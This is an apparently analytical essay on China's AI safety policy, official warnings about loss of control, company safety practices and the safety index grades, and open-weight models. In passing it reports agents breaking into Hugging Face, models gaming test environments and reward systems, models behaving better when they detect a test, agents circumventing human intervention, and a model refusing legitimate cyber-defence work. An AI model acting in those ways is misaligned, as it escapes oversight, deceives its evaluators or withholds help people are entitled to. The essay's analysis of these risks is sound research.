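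His words are broad enough for those commentators to interpret them in very different ways. Two days after the speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and misused data as examples of the risks. Five days later, after OpenAI's disclosure, Zhong Yan wrote on the same website that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong cited the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will escape control completely, and blamed the Hugging Face incident partly on America's preference for markets over safety.

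Xi also spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks", another phrase that people have explained differently. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* opinion article, Zhang Hongshi (2026) groups AI's invented answers and deepfakes with the endogenous and application risks. He counts systems that escape control and malicious misuse as derivative risks. Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, uses "derivative" more narrowly, for cases where an AI agent does things people neither want nor authorised even though the technology has no defect.

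According to *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), on the news site Guangming Online, Fang told a conference on 20 November that there is no evidence that AI is conscious, but that an agent can be dangerous without being conscious. He said that an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. He blames reinforcement learning in particular, because rewarding only the best result can weaken the constraints on how a model achieves it.

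Fang proposes four limits. AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, and improve itself but not approve its own upgrades. It may use resources and tools, but not keep acquiring resources on its own or expand its own permissions. So Fang would allow a laboratory to use AI to build better AI, as long as people decide whether to adopt each new version.

Even some people who oppose slowing AI down accept part of this. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory and once briefed Xi, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear is no reason to restrict it. But he would restrict systems that could go beyond their design or change their own goals, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian news report relaying the South China Morning Post.

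State security officials think about control quite differently. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published one of the most detailed official warnings so far, which NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* summarises. He worries mainly that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes and bots to spread political rumours, and that foreign spies will use AI to collect secrets. He also mentions AI's growing ability to find and exploit software flaws. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, expressed similar fears in November on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wants faster legislation and a national network that uses AI to detect threats.

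Chen and Fu worry mainly that the Party might lose control of society, rather than that people might lose control of AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, sees preserving Party control as inseparable from China's whole effort in AI. The two fears can lead to opposite policies. Fu's network would give AI access to data from many government agencies and industries, which someone who feared losing control of AI would hesitate to do.

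### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi* printed a much starker warning, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong contributor jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

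The translation of "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain. In English, the term usually means accelerating recursive self-improvement. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some Chinese readers take it that way. Both senses could describe a sudden jump in ability, but the looser one doesn't require AI to have built its own successors. The reference to human survival is much harder to read in a weaker sense.

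Articles in *Qiushi* don't all have the same authority. A speech by Xi is policy, but an article by a professor may show only that the editors found an idea acceptable. Manoj's *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition* describes an issue from early 2026 that opened with an excerpt from a speech by Xi. The issue also included a contribution from the journal's editorial department, an article by Sun Maosong on how language models are affecting the production of knowledge, and a fairly critical article about basic research. In July, *Qiushi* ran *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of people", 2026) under the pen name Wen Ping.

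The date of the November article is also weak evidence of a change in policy. The article appeared three days before Xi met President Trump, which could suggest a diplomatic signal, but *Qiushi* comes out at the start and middle of each month, so the timing may just reflect its regular schedule.

Two articles from the following weeks give little sign that the Party had adopted a new position on human extinction, which other official writers would probably have repeated. According to Hoje Macau, Fu wrote about deepfakes, biased algorithms and the manipulation of opinion. Zhang Hongshi, whose article *Qiushi* put on its website on 1 December, mentioned systems that escape control but neither an intelligence explosion nor human survival. He quoted Xi's July speech instead. So Xi's position is still that people must keep control of AI, and the earlier *Qiushi* article shows how far a writer may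 now go in describing what would happen if they lost it.

Official media had already printed views that go further than policy. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a brain-inspired AI researcher, told *People's Daily* (2026) that the usual method of teaching models human values, in which people rate a model's answers, would probably fail with superintelligence. He said it was better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to lead humanity into a disaster from which it could not recover. China Daily ran excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

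### Institutes, scientists and summits

Britain and the United States have each set up a government body whose staff test advanced models. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started work in 2025 as a network of existing universities and institutes. It represents Chinese researchers abroad and organises meetings, such as the one in July 2025 at which companies updated a voluntary safety pledge. Like the British and American bodies, it depends largely on companies' cooperation, but it relies on its members' laboratories rather than its own testing staff. Some members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build models themselves, which gives the association expertise but makes it less independent.

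Chinese and Western scientists also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua started in October 2023 with the Western AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The 2024 dialogue was in Venice, and in September of that year Yao and others signed a statement asking governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that attackers with limited technical skill could have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. These statements show what some leading Chinese scientists think, but they don't commit the Chinese government to anything.

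China's official diplomacy is more concerned with access to AI than with its risks. The foreign ministry released a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, and a year later China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026), a state-media account in Beijing Review, reports that the launch included promises of 5,000 training places for developing countries and help with weather warnings and farming. The article mentions risk prevention but says more about the gap between rich and poor countries. China leads in cheap, open models, so it has an obvious interest in such an organisation, whatever it thinks about AGI.

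The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). American officials called the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An agreement about "super intelligence" could therefore be about chatbots, and neither government's use of the term shows that it expects machines far beyond human ability.

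Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Neither leader had said what the guardrails would be. Trump also told the summit on the day of the meeting that America would "oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He could still accept a narrow agreement between two governments, but probably not the global rules that China says it wants.

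### Would a government uninterested in AGI write this?

Chinese regulators evidently think that systems short of AGI can escape control, so these warnings don't by themselves show an interest in AGI. CNCERT was worried that an agent might delete someone's email, and Fang's account applies to any system that can plan and use tools. A government that cared only about the AI+ initiative's adoption targets would still have good reason to make sure that agents follow instructions.

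Some of the warnings make sense only for far more capable systems. They describe AI that gathers resources and copies itself to gain power, and the *Qiushi* article is about AI that could end human life. These texts are good evidence that people in official positions take such systems seriously, but a government can worry about systems it has no plans to build. Zhong's example of AI out of control was American, and Beijing has to prepare for an accident at OpenAI whether or not any Chinese laboratory is trying to catch up.

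Fan's article is better evidence of interest in AGI, because Fan asks directly whether society needs it. Fan answers that AGI is not unwanted, but that nobody should want a version that is "general in capability but out of control in governance". This answer combines a wish for AGI with a fear of it, as we would expect from the argument. But Fan is a researcher at a ministry's institute, writing under a personal byline, and cannot commit the ministry to this view.

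The United States fits poorly with the argument that official warnings about AI risk are a reliable sign of interest in AGI. Its companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and Trump boasts that America leads the world in it. Yet he told the November summit that the technology was "almost completely good" and promised not to let anyone stifle it. By that measure, China would seem much more interested in AGI than America, which hardly anyone believes. How much a government warns probably depends more on its attitude to regulation, and on which country it expects to cause an accident, than on its interest in AGI.

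Rules for models still inside the laboratory would be stronger evidence that officials expect Chinese developers to build dangerous AI. Officials would otherwise have little reason to require developers to test unreleased models for self-replication, or to stop work when a model crosses a threshold. China's binding rules still focus on what reaches the public. If Beijing adopted the proposal by Zhang and colleagues and applied it before release, it would be preparing for dangerous AI from Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.

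## What tests and audits show about company safety practice

Chinese law doesn't yet require developers to test their models for the most severe dangers, and the companies have published very little such testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers three Chinese companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. By June 2026 none of them had published a frontier safety policy or a set of tests for dangerous abilities, while all five American companies in the index had published both, at least in part. Interest in AGI does not seem to explain the difference, because DeepSeek, whose founder puts AGI ahead of products, came last of the three.

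### How the index grades companies

The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas and gave them evidence on 37 indicators. The experts include Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who has argued for slowing down to make superintelligence safe. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

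| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Five American companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- to C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F to B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D to B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F to D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F to B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D to B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.65) to C+ (2.66) |

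Anthropic had the highest score and xAI the lowest of the American companies. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI, while DeepSeek beat only the French company Mistral, which scored 0.33.

The two better-rated Chinese companies got their best marks on current harms, where they beat Meta. This area covers models' safety benchmark results and each company's record of real incidents, handling of user data and military work. Reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety, and xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors. They thought Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected and praised the company for disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave.

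The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just doesn't disclose it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It tried to fill the gaps with a survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. If that is true, DeepSeek's F for risk assessment partly reflects secrecy.

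Some indicators also fit Chinese companies badly, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for AI and reporting to a scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies. Another is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge of that question.

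On the other hand, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area, and these rules seem to have helped Chinese companies' ratings. The institute believes those ratings owe more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own leadership on safety. It is therefore unclear whether the index underrates them overall.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Z.ai's grade fell from D to D- between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, DeepSeek's fell from D to F, and Alibaba's stayed at D-. These changes are small, and the institute added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions. Z.ai's answers about its plans are more informative than the grade changes. According to the 2025 edition, the company had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk. In 2026 it said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, but had not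 published it because the field was changing fast and many uncertainties remained.

### Two sets of promises

The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, through the state-backed AI Industry Alliance, deals mostly with process. Zhang and colleagues quote promises to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Signatories also promised to set up a system for handling security flaws. The July 2025 update, which five more companies signed, added a promise to better assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". That phrase could mean biological weapons or something much milder.

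A company could keep all these promises without publishing anything, so the lack of published results doesn't show that signatories broke them, but it does prevent outsiders from checking. DeepSeek and Alibaba both signed in 2024, and the institute found no published tests of dangerous abilities for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese model releases suggests that this is typical.

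Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 agreed to develop frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about a two-week visit that July, Chinese signatories never published theirs. The host calls this a real failure. His best guess is that Chinese companies and officials both consider standards to be the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping.

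American companies have published safety frameworks but have also weakened them. Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have diluted or abandoned similar promises, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. Outsiders can at least see these changes, whereas they would not know if DeepSeek or Alibaba had an internal policy and relaxed it.

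### What companies test before release

Published tests by American companies cover several kinds of danger. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe how much Claude Opus 4.7 could help someone make known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments and had it attack 15 simulated computer networks. Google DeepMind studied whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate people's beliefs in conversation.

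Meta's tests of Muse Spark show how a frontier safety policy is supposed to work. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta added safeguards, judged that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model. Meta made this judgement itself, but readers can see the threshold and the reasons for the decision.

Z.ai's report on its GLM-5 model has no equivalent. The closest thing in it is a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can find security flaws in real open-source software. The institute doesn't count this as risk assessment, although Anthropic used the same benchmark, with 1,507 tasks, in its own cyber testing. A high score can be a selling point for a coding model or a sign of risk. It becomes part of a safety assessment only if the developer says which score would be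 dangerous and what the company would do if a model reached it.

Four of the American companies also let outsiders test their models before release. The British government's AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for cyber skills and signs of misalignment. OpenAI used that institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several private groups. Google DeepMind and Meta hired outside testers including Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of Alibaba or DeepSeek commissioning such tests, and Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none.

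Outside testing is not fully independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers and make the final decision on what appears in their own reports. OpenAI's outside tests finished after many of its employees had started using the model, too late to catch a danger inside the company. None of the nine American and Chinese companies had independent experts check its internal evaluations.

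Z.ai is the only Chinese company that described its safety staff. It said its Safety Center has at least ten technical employees, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. It also claimed that it ran a full emergency drill in the past year and that it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Such a rollback would help if a model on Z.ai's own servers went wrong, but it would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

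### A Chinese framework for frontier risks

The closest Chinese equivalent to the American companies' policies comes from a research institute. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they hope developers of general-purpose AI will adopt. Zhang and colleagues report that the framework has detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

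Each danger has two thresholds, which divide models into three tiers. The "yellow line" is an early warning. As a model approaches it, the developer should add protection and oversight before continuing. The "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release.

In biology, for example, one red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. A developer would first predict how capable a planned model will be using "scaling laws", which relate a model's ability to the resources used to train it. The developer would then test the finished model on biology question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, and keep monitoring it after release.

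Written questions can show that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not that an amateur could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The best evidence on that would come from an "uplift trial", in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine companies' current flagship models, so this weakness is not specific to Chinese companies.

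The framework's other weakness is that nobody has to follow it. Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, calls the Shanghai laboratory perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator of frontier models. It runs OpenCompass, which tests open and proprietary models on hundreds of benchmarks. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might evaluate.

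According to Triolo, Shanghai builds the testing equipment, while researchers in Beijing decide which risks to test for. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, for instance, has a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench as part of its work on autonomous agents, embodied AI and catastrophic risks. China therefore has people who can do this testing but lacks an independent body with the authority to require it.

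### How Chinese models do when others test them

Concordia AI also runs a public website that plots safety against ability for 47 frontier models. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. FAR.AI, a safety research group, tests how easily people can get round models' safeguards. The Cognitive Revolution reports that both groups found the strongest protection in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, weaker protection in Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the weakest in Chinese models.

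This result is more credible because two organisations in different countries agree on it. Both have a professional interest in showing that safety needs more work, but no obvious reason to prefer American models. One might even expect Concordia AI to favour Chinese models, since it works with Chinese developers and co-wrote the Shanghai framework. Anthropic, which comes out well, sponsored the podcast episode, though the host spends most of it defending China's record.

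The host also argues that most of the reported gap would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, because they raise the American average so much. The safety index allows only a rough check of this, because it grades companies' practices and not just their models. Its five American companies average 1.78 and its three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04. Without OpenAI and Anthropic the gap falls to 0.59, so those two account for a little under half of the original gap. Leaving out Google DeepMind as well reduces it to about 0.25. The host is right that a few companies account for most of the American lead, but on this measure Google DeepMind is one of them.

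A model's own safeguards are only part of what protects the public. In China, a separate monitor may watch a chatbot's conversations and cut them off, and regulators judge the whole service. A test of the model alone would miss this protection and make the official chatbot look more dangerous than it is. But the test would be fair for a downloaded copy, because whoever runs the copy can leave the monitor out. The host thinks Chinese officials underrate this problem because they believe they could remove a dangerous model from China's own internet, though no other government could do the same in its own country.

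Refusing more requests doesn't always make people safer, so a test that counts only refusals can give a better mark to a model that fails to help defenders. According to Kristy Loke in the Shanghai collection, defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because an American model had refused to help with cyber defence.

Chinese official bodies have also done some testing. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and judged two of them high risk. This unfavourable result is somewhat more credible because the academy published it even though the government wants these companies to succeed. But a test of code-writing reveals little about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

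### Do companies that want AGI do more about safety?

If wanting AGI made developers take safety more seriously, the companies most committed to AGI should have the best safety records.

| Company | Stated aim | Frontier safety policy | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Outside tests before release | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI that can improve AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
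| OpenAI | AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Superintelligence, alongside social media | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | AGI, with coding agents as a main product | No | No | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Superintelligence, alongside cloud services | No | No | None found | 0.87 |
| xAI | AGI | Yes | Some | Not disclosed | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | AGI ahead of products | No | No | None found | 0.47 |
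| Mistral | AI for businesses | No | No | None found | 0.33 |

The American companies fit this prediction only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest, and Meta, which has a huge social media and advertising business, ranks below them. But xAI, which also wants AGI, ranks below Meta. The Chinese companies contradict the prediction, since Alibaba, which has shops and cloud services, ranks above DeepSeek.

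Three Chinese companies are far too few to show whether a company's aims affect its safety practice. If aims made no difference and the order were random, DeepSeek would still come last one time in three. Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores differ by only 0.01, which is too little to rank one above the other. DeepSeek could change the result by publishing a single policy.

The index also omits the companies that would make the best comparison, such as Baidu and Huawei, whose heads have stressed applications. It covers developers of leading models, nearly all of which say they want AGI or something beyond it. Baidu and Huawei both signed the 2024 pledge, as did DeepSeek, so signing it doesn't distinguish companies focused on applications from those pursuing AGI either. A proper test would compare DeepSeek and Z.ai with Chinese companies that only sell applications, make the same comparison in the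 United States, and include each company's private safety practices.

"AGI" may also mean something less alarming to Chinese developers. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company with that goal could think of safety mainly as making the AI a reliable worker. He reports that the laboratories generally equate safety with following government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

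### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese laboratories blame a shortage of chips. Several people told Graylin in Shanghai that American restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. They want the restrictions lifted, so they had a motive to say this. A shortage could explain why a company doesn't run long tests with many AI agents, but not why it doesn't ask its model 350 questions about virology, which needs very little computing, or write a safety policy, which needs none. xAI, which American chip controls don't restrict, also scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

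The number of safety staff could matter more. A team of about ten people that must satisfy Chinese regulators and protect a popular product may have nobody left to study deception. OpenAI did not give the Future of Life Institute a headcount, but it listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. However, staff numbers also depend on what a company cares about. A laboratory worried about loss of control could move people from building models to testing them.

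Differences in the law explain some of the gap in what companies publish. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. American companies therefore get credit in the index for some things the law requires. Chinese companies have had to put their effort into filings and content tests, which the index's reviewers value less. But Anthropic published its first policy long before any such law, and xAI's policy did not score well despite the legal requirements.

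Releasing open-weight models makes some safety measures impossible. A developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers, and users can train the safeguards away. Mistral, which also releases open models, is at the bottom of the index with DeepSeek. Open release is a reason for less monitoring afterward, but it calls for more testing beforehand. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be good at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, to find out the worst that someone else could do with it. OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private.

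The scores match how far a company is behind the leaders better than they match its interest in AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been among the first to build the most capable models, and they do the most testing. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026. A company that is behind can argue that others have already released stronger models without disaster. This excuse is weaker for an open-weight model, because a company can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous but can't recall one that people have downloaded. If Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek catch up and start publishing tests for dangerous abilities, being behind was probably the main reason they hadn't done so before. If they catch up and still publish none, it is more likely that they consider such testing the government's responsibility.

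## How orientation could shape safety research and norms

Too few companies publish their safety work to show whether wanting AGI makes a developer more careful, so there are only conflicting arguments about how a research community's aims would affect its safety work. One argument is that a country interested in applications will neglect the risk of losing control of AI. Another is that the same country will be safer because it will build dangerous systems later.

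### Do people study a danger they don't expect?

Researchers choose problems they expect to matter during their careers. Losing control of AI matters most once AI is about as capable as the people supervising it. So researchers who think AI that capable is far off will study other problems.

According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, one major state-affiliated Chinese think tank accepted in a report that people could lose control of AGI, but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. According to Mint's *AI race*, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating, and said developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks".

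The premise that loss of control will become a problem only with AGI is weak. A recent DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang Wenfeng warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Mint also reports that US-based Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a closed test environment. An engineer whose agent has deleted a customer's files has a reason to study control, whatever she thinks about AGI.

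Forecasts are also a poor guide to how much safety work people do. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia expected human-level machines much sooner than North Americans did, yet in 2023 Chinese groups were still publishing only a handful of frontier safety papers a month. The Cognitive Revolution, citing Concordia AI's database, reports that they were publishing 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Its host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred. Some Chinese researchers may have come to take AGI more seriously over those three years, but they also had far more capable AI agents to worry about.

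Researchers' expectations about AI capabilities may influence which control problems they choose. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are now "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AGI but not artificial superintelligence. A researcher with that outlook would want to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but might see little point in asking how people could check the work of a system far smarter than they are.

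### Safety work that comes from products

A product that fails can hurt customers and embarrass officials, so companies and regulators work to prevent failures even if they have no interest in AGI. On this argument, a country that puts AI into many products will do plenty of safety work, but mostly on reliability, content, robot safety and legal liability.

China has a good deal of safety work on particular applications. Concordia AI reports that the country's new rules on AI companions ban services that offer minors a virtual partner or family member, though regulators dropped some requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale. The standards committee TC260 has published a 90-page report on the risks of autonomous agents, including risks in how they perceive and plan. In robotics, a paper from November 2025 studied attacks on models that turn camera images and instructions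 into a robot's movements, and a follow-up in April 2026 trained such models to withstand disturbances.

Companies with established products may even be more careful than those pursuing AGI. After two weeks of conversations in China, the host of The Cognitive Revolution thought that big companies such as Alibaba, Ant and Tencent were more inclined to do safety work than the start-ups, which were racing to catch up. A payments company has a lot to lose if an AI system misdirects its customers' money. But the host's sources were anonymous, and he couldn't determine the reason for the difference.

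Whether this work carries over to more general systems depends largely on whether it assumes that the system won't try to defeat it. An emergency stop button works on a warehouse robot because the robot does nothing to protect itself. It might not work on an agent that has copied itself to another computer. Similarly, a company can test a careers chatbot with a thousand questions and assume that it will answer customers the same way. That assumption fails if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it. "Evaluation faking", a 2025 paper that is among the Chinese papers on the host's list, examines this problem.

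Permission limits, activity logs and the ability to restore an earlier version should carry over better, since developers will want them for any agent. But a very capable agent would find more ways around them. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, in its tests of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were getting better while safety against loss of control stagnated, which is some evidence that ordinary safeguards can improve without control improving too.

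### Can a follower borrow its safety?

Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms are keener on AGI than most analysts believe. He also told Thompson that they see themselves as "fast followers" and think they can use the results of American laboratories' work on the hard problems of alignment and security. This could lead them to do little about AGI's dangers.

This can work only if American laboratories encounter each danger first, publish what they learn, and find solutions that also work on Chinese models. Chorzempa describes the companies' view without defending it.

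American laboratories publish a lot, and Chinese researchers read it closely. One large Chinese technology company told the host of The Cognitive Revolution that it has an AI agent write a daily report on the American safety debate. But laboratories have less reason to publish the data that trains their safeguards, or exactly how they protect a model from theft, because attackers would benefit as much as other developers.

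Researchers in both countries evidently share safety ideas or develop similar ones at the same time. At an event around the July 2026 Shanghai conference, a Chinese group presented a method for "mixture-of-experts" models, which pass each piece of text to a few of their many specialised parts. The group wanted to isolate dangerous abilities in certain parts, so that a developer could switch those parts off or remove them. AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a similar approach the same month. The host believes the Chinese group developed its method independently, though he could find no paper to check.

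Finished safeguards are harder to borrow than ideas. A developer has to fit them to a particular model, test them, and update them as people find ways around them. That takes staff, and Z.ai has told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre has only about ten technical people. A provider also can't monitor an open-weight model that runs on somebody else's computer.

Some start-ups rely more on American experience than on American methods. They reason that if a model of a certain ability were going to cause a disaster, a similar one from OpenAI or Anthropic would have done so in the year since its release. The host compares this to Meta's position when it released its open Llama models, and thinks events have so far proved Meta right. But OpenAI can monitor how people use a closed model and cut off their access, so a year without a disaster is weaker evidence about a model that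 anyone can download and alter.

There may also be no year in which to learn from an American model before a comparable Chinese one is released. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). If American companies don't release their strongest models, a Chinese company could be the first to release a model of that ability to the public.

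Even if American laboratories publish everything, relying on their solutions works less well for a Chinese laboratory as it catches up. Suppose an American laboratory discovers a danger in January and publishes a solution in September. A Chinese laboratory nine months behind meets the danger in October, when the solution is already available. One that is only four months behind meets it in May and has to manage without the solution until September.

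The gap is already uneven, and a company that is behind overall can still lead in a particular skill. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (CNAS, 2026) reports that within a day of its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. Leading in this narrow skill doesn't mean that Moonshot will be the first to encounter a serious danger.

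A few Chinese companies have started to do more of their own safety work. Concordia AI's newsletters from September and October 2026 cover a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's work to stop agents from cheating their reward systems. Thorbecke likewise thinks China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. These efforts are recent, and a company could do all of this and still leave the harder research to Americans.

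### Aiming at AGI may create the danger

A country could do very little safety research and still be safe if it had nothing dangerous to control. The arguments so far leave out this possibility because they treat safety research as the thing to maximise. The most severe risks come from highly capable systems that act on their own. Laboratories that aim at AGI will build these systems sooner than those that don't, and may do so before anyone knows how to control them. An applied orientation would then be safer even if it led to fewer papers on control.

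On Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line, safety rises as fast as ability. A laboratory with excellent safeguards could still be below the line if its models are more powerful still, while one with modest safeguards and weak models could be on it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a company that does far more safety research than any in China.

However, the argument holds only if applied developers stay away from dangerous systems, and commercial demand may push them to build such systems. Customers want agents that can finish a long job without supervision. Mint says the Chinese industry has been putting significantly more resources into agents and that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. A company that has never mentioned AGI could still give an agent access to thousands of bank accounts. Kimi K3's behaviour in testing is not a good example of the danger of applications,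 though, because Moonshot says its goal is AGI.

Some safety research also requires powerful models. For example, researchers can't study how a model behaves when it detects a test until some model can detect one. A country that builds only modest systems will depend on others for this knowledge, and its restraint won't protect it if another country builds AGI anyway. The argument for restraint is therefore much stronger for the world as a whole than for one country. People would have more time to prepare if every laboratory aimed at applications, but if only Chinese laboratories did, American laboratories would mainly determine when AGI arrived.

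Current evidence gives no reason to excuse China on these grounds either. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found Chinese models visibly below the 45-degree line, and says people in the Chinese field don't much dispute it.

### What open weights spread

Releasing a model's weights openly lets academics do safety research on it without a company's permission, but it also lets criminals strip out its safeguards.

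China's choices matter a great deal here because many people around the world build on its models and may inherit the safety decisions of Chinese developers. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (models made by modifying existing ones) now start from a Chinese model. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives and that Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on it.

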